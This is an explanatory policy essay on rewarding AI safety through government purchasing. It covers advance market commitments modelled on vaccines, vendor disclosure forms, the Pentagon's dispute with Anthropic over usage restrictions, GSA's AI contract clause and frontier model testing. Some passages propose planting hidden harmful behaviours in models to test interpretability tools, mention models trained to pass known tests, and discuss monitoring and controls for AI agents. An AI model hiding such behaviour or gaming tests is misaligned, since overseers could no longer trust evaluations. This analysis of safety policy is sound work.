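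The five-year figure comes from a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the international vaccine alliance that ran the AMC, supported at about the same time without an AMC. Pneumococcal coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. On that basis, the AMC would account for the vaccination of 67 million more infants. But the two vaccines differed in other ways. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* points to a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization and to other programmes that promoted the pneumococcal vaccine, and concludes that the faster uptake cannot all be credited to the AMC.

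The critics seem to be right that the advance market commitment (AMC) for pneumococcal vaccines did not spur invention. When it began, rich countries already had a pneumococcal vaccine, and versions suited to developing countries were in late-stage trials. Médecins Sans Frontières' Access Campaign (2020) calls this choice of disease a flaw from the outset. Gavi's second evaluation found no evidence that the AMC had accelerated research on new vaccines, but it did find that manufacturers had expanded supply and introduced cheaper multi-dose vials.

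It is harder to tell whether the sponsors overpaid. Activists argued that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which firms would have taken part, which nobody outside the firms knew. They calculate that, because a vaccine is worth so much more than it costs, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse. They warn that the exact percentage depends on what else the money could have bought. They also concede that both firms kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

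### An advance commitment for AI safety tools

The vaccine advance market commitment (AMC) worked best at getting firms to build factories. That would not help much with safety software, because software costs almost nothing to copy. The hard part of making a safety tool is inventing it, and the vaccine case offers no evidence that an AMC speeds up invention.

Kremer and colleagues think an advance market commitment (AMC) for a more distant target could bring larger benefits. Pull funding is most useful there because the sponsor knows least about which approaches might work. They recommend that users pay part of the price, so that the sponsor does not spend a fortune on a product that meets the specification but nobody wants. They also point out that sharing the fund among several suppliers weakens the incentive to be first. Independent toolmakers are not in the AGI race, so a sponsor could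 offer most of the fund to whoever builds the first working tool without making that race worse.

In 2024 a reader commented on Pinsent's post that a group was thinking about an AMC for AI safety credits, but didn't explain what a credit would certify. Deciding what to certify is the main difficulty, and how hard this is varies a lot from one tool to another.

Verified software would be the easiest to specify. A sponsor could ask for a program that guards a developer's model files, together with a mathematical proof that it never releases them without authorisation. A computer can check the proof, so the sponsor and the firm would have little reason to dispute whether the firm had earned its money. They might still disagree about whether the proof covered the attacks that matter.

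For secure chips, a sponsor might require hardware that keeps an accurate record of its use even if the owner tampers with it. Independent teams could spend six months trying to break it, with a bonus if they succeed. Even if they all fail, a government with more money and time might still break it.

Interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what is happening inside a model, are probably the most valuable of the three and the hardest to specify. An independent body could train 40 models and hide a harmful behaviour in 20 of them. To qualify, a tool would have to flag at least 16 of those 20 and no more than two of the others. Random guessing would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing. But behaviours that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, and firms would design their tools to find the planted kind. The body would need new models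 for every attempt. Those models would also have to stay close to the frontier, or the sponsor could pay for a tool that works only on obsolete systems.

Politics could weaken any of these specifications. Kremer and colleagues expect firms to lobby for wording that suits their own products and excludes their rivals'. Politicians tend to prefer targets that will produce results before they leave office. Both pressures favour tools that are nearly finished, which is roughly what happened with the vaccine. One remedy Kremer and colleagues suggest is to launch several commitments together, some for quick results and some for distant ones.

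### Can public buyers check safety claims?

Rewarding safety requires someone to find out whether a system is safe, and most public buyers currently rely on what the seller tells them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete a form with 23 open questions about their systems. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed forms and interviewed nine vendors and ten public employees. Agencies wanted to use the forms to assess risk, but vendors often treated them as marketing and left out details of how they had designed and tested their systems. The coalition mostly checks forms for completeness rather than accuracy.

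The vendors had good reason to say little, since a frank answer could help a competitor or a plaintiff. The forms were voluntary and often public, so confidential disclosures required by contract, with penalties for false statements, would probably produce better answers. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, but they also want testing or outside evaluation.

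Many buyers could not do that testing themselves. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Five of the cities could not develop their own AI. Employees said they knew much less than vendors did and had little leverage over them. Cities could also acquire cheap or free AI tools without the usual checks, because many purchasing rules apply only above a certain price. The sample leaned towards large cities, and smaller ones may well be worse off.

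Giving these buyers a checklist does not solve the problem. For *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) asked a Harvard laboratory to find ways to satisfy a World Economic Forum checklist while defeating its purpose. One way was for a vendor to say that its algorithm was too complex to explain, when a simpler one might have been just as accurate. Buyers could also be misled by a system for predicting reoffending that makes equally many mistakes about black and white people, if its mistakes are to rate black people as high risk and white people as low risk. A buyer who checks only overall accuracy would approve that system, but an expert would know to check which kinds of mistakes it makes about each group.

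A city might not need its own experts if a central body could test a system once for everyone. Some of the governments that Zick and colleagues spoke to already had expert units, and the most sophisticated built evaluation tools that many agencies could use. Britain and the United States also have national bodies that test frontier models. Central testing would spread the cost, and a central body's refusal to certify a model would matter far more than a complaint from one city.

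This reply seems largely right for products that governments buy, provided that testing is compulsory. Officials told Zick and colleagues that it was hard to get agencies to ask the expert units for help, even when the agencies were buying only a few AI systems a year. The reply is less convincing for the AGI race, because developers may take the worst risks with models they use only internally. To inspect those models, the government would need a contract that gave it access, and a large developer could refuse to sign one.

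## What governments have rewarded when buying AI, 2025 to 2026

Naudé and Dimitri wanted public buyers to reward safety. In 2025 and 2026, the British government mostly rewarded performance. The American government fought hardest over whether suppliers could restrict its use of their models. Both governments also asked for safety, but on a smaller scale.

### Britain's purchases

In November 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised £100 million for a new generation of AI chips. She modelled the promise on the government's purchase of Covid-19 vaccines, according to the news report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. In June 2026 the government raised the sum to £150 million, as part of a £750 million supercomputer for researchers and start-ups. It calls the promise an advance market commitment. The chips are for inference, the everyday running of a trained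 model.

To qualify, chips must meet technical specifications agreed in advance and outperform the best current hardware, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The announcement doesn't list safety among the criteria. This is understandable, because running the same model on two chips and comparing the results is much easier than testing a model for safety. But cheaper inference helps everyone who runs AI, including the developers racing to build AGI.

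The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) also includes £18 million for research on hardware security, such as chips that prevent the memory errors attackers exploit. Britain is using pull funding for performance and push funding for security, and is putting about eight times as much money into performance. Memory security is also a different problem from checking how a developer uses its chips.

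The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme launched on 31 August 2026 with up to £100 million. It is closer to pre-commercial procurement, and firms again keep their intellectual property. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most should be worth £1–3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). Only start-ups and other small or medium-sized firms registered in Britain can apply, so the scheme cannot reward frontier developers.

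One of its first four competitions is about safety. Firms will work with the National Cyber Security Centre to look for ways to manage the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes two possible products. One is an evidence-based method for an organisation's security chief to judge the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting. The other would reduce that risk through the agent's design, monitoring and controls. The buyers prefer solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software.

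This is the nearest British equivalent to buying safety tools from firms outside the AGI race. According to their descriptions, the other competitions are meant to make the health service more productive, make computing more efficient and speed up the use of AI in defence. The defence competition requires secure systems, but its description also states a high tolerance for immature technology. Officials and independent experts will judge applications against more detailed criteria, which may include safety. Even if the agent competition received a quarter of the money, it would have £25 million, a sixth of the amount committed to chips.

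Britain has also considered buying safety research more directly. The science and technology department (DSIT) told companies in its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* that the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, might set up a framework for buying frontier AI research from several suppliers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

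By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 demanded models free from suppliers' usage policies, as the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman describes in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026). The strategy also treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend, so a buyer with those priorities would reward developers for haste.

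Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

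The consequences went beyond the original contract. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic from its purchasing programmes for the whole federal government.

The government argues that Congress, the courts and elected officials should decide what the military may do, and that a private supplier should not add its own rules. It also worries that a company can change software after delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern in the appeals court's majority opinion, writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised. An army that relies on a model does need to know that it will work. Anthropic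 replies that some uses are dangerous enough for a supplier to refuse, and that the government punished it for saying so.

Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to label it a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

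On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

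None of this directly tests the proposal to reward safe AGI development, because the parties disagreed about how the military could use an existing model. A developer could accept every lawful use and still be very careful in its research. But the government did use its purchasing power against a restriction that a frontier developer had adopted for safety reasons, and the developer risked a $200 million contract to keep that restriction.

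### The GSA clause

On 6 March 2026, the day of the Pentagon's removal order, GSA issued a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required suppliers to retrain their models.

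There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Some refusals protect only the supplier's reputation, as Tillipman acknowledges, and removing them would not make the answers worse. Many agencies also lack the expertise to negotiate their own terms, so a strong standard clause may be their only protection.

But other refusals exist because the supplier does not trust the model's answers. A company might block a medical question because the model could be confidently wrong. Removing the block could violate the clause's separate truthfulness requirement. Tillipman points out that GSA did not specify who would bear the loss if an agency relied on the wrong answer. The draft also covered image recognition and autonomous systems, where a supplier's limits may be part of the safety engineering.

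The exception for retraining might have pushed suppliers towards safeguards that the government understood less well. A supplier could apparently have kept a refusal that it had trained into its model, but it would have had to switch off a separate filter, which is easier to inspect and adjust.

The same GSA draft would have forbidden suppliers to enforce some of their guardrails, but it also contained several terms that could improve safety. Suppliers would have had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened safety guardrails. They would also have had to summarize the steps an AI system took to reach its output. The government could have tested the system for safety with its own benchmarks.

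On 17 June GSA published a revision that dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government's licence now covered only the purposes in the contract. Industry had objected strongly to the March version, so commercial pressure probably did as much as concern about safety to remove the ban.

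GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets agencies depart from GSA's usual purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Suppliers still have to report weaker guardrails within seven days, and the government can still run its own safety tests (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. These terms could be useful, but they set no minimum level of safety and don't reward a supplier for being safer than its competitors.

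### From voluntary tests to purchasing requirements

A government with a trusted way to test models could require a minimum result or reward better ones. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor have had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. In March 2026, CAISI also agreed to help GSA evaluate AI for a platform that federal agencies use to try out models.

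In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that builds on this access. Developers can voluntarily let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark focused on cyber capabilities. Officials had until 1 August to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

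Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that purchasing rules could make this testing compulsory in practice, and describes three pathways.

1. Congress could pass a law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than separate federal and commercial versions, and private customers began asking for the same evidence of accessibility.
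2. The president could act through purchasing policy. FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office. Suppliers soon needed its approval in practice to sell cloud services to agencies, and Congress later put the programme into law.
3. Individual agencies could add testing to their own contracts, without any new law or government-wide rule. A main contractor could also demand it from the companies that supply its AI.

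On any of these pathways, testing could be a floor, which is a pass-or-fail condition for winning a contract, or a discriminator, which only improves a bidder's score. Suppose an agency marks bids out of 100 and gives 10 points for taking part in government tests. A developer that refuses can still win with a much better or cheaper product. If taking part is a floor, that developer is excluded, however good its bid. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed safety reviews before federal sales, which would be something like a floor.

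Tillipman thinks a discriminator, which earns bidders extra points, is often more powerful at first than a minimum requirement, because firms change their behaviour before anyone announces a requirement. An agency can later make it a requirement. This seems plausible for cloud security, but five of the largest AI developers already have testing agreements, so points for taking part in testing would hardly separate them. To reward safety, the agency would have to give points for the test results.

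The June order is not well designed for that. A "covered" label means that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, which gives a buyer little information about how carefully the developer built it. A developer could in principle even benefit commercially from crossing the danger threshold, because the order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get access to covered models where appropriate.

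Tillipman mainly objects that nobody outside the process can examine the standard. The threshold is classified, and developers have no right to see their assessments. A company that loses a contract could challenge the visible terms of the competition, but might never be able to challenge the benchmark behind them. She accepts that the test questions should stay secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She proposes instead that CAISI publish a common method and that accredited outside assessors run the tests, with the NSA supplying classified details where necessary.

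Secrecy also weakens the incentive, because a developer cannot sensibly invest in meeting a standard it has never seen. Publishing the kinds of behaviour that count and the scores required would give developers a target without revealing the test questions. However, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, although testing continued.

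### How much leverage do governments have?

*Fortune* reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A $200 million contract like Anthropic's would be 0.4% of that, even if the government spent it all in one year. Total government spending is larger than one contract, but ten such contracts a year would still be only 4%. In the contract model, payments of this relative size barely changed a rich firm's effort.

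The British sums are similar or smaller. The £150 million for chips is roughly $200 million, and the largest contract under the Sovereign AI scheme equals a little over two hours of OpenAI's revenue. Such a contract could still transform a start-up that makes safety tools.

Federal AI requirements can reach far more firms than the government pays directly. For example, a small company might sell an agency a document-analysis tool built on a frontier model. If its contract includes AI requirements, the company has a strong reason to demand that the model's developer meet them too, because false assurances to the government can lead to triple damages. The Energy Department already requires contractors to apply its rules on "unbiased" AI to subcontractors at every level.

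The small company may be unable to make the developer agree, though. Tillipman calls this a David and Goliath problem because the contractor answers for a much larger firm whose work it cannot check. GSA has also narrowed its requirements. Its final clause generally does not apply to AI that contractors use only internally, and contractors need to pass it on only to subcontractors that handle government data. An unreleased model in a developer's laboratory would normally have no such data, so these rules would not apply to it.

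It is also uncertain whether safer products made for the federal government would become the commercial standard, as accessible ones did. Anthropic gave national security customers different terms from its other customers, so a developer can evidently keep separate arrangements for the government. But changes to a model's training would be harder to confine to one customer than changes to its terms of use.

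The better reply, which Tillipman emphasises, is that the government is also a regulator and controls access to federal business. A developer that refuses one condition may lose access to many agencies and contractors. OpenAI promised within days to comply with the June order. But it had other reasons to do so, since the details were still open and cooperation was a good argument against compulsory rules. Anthropic's refusal in February suggests that even the threat of wider exclusion does not always make a developer comply.

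This power is probably much greater than the value of any one contract, but it can serve very different goals. A presidential memorandum issued within days of the June order directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against its AI policies. A later president could use the same approach to demand independent safety tests. Developers would then have to decide whether to make expensive changes to meet a requirement that the next administration might drop.
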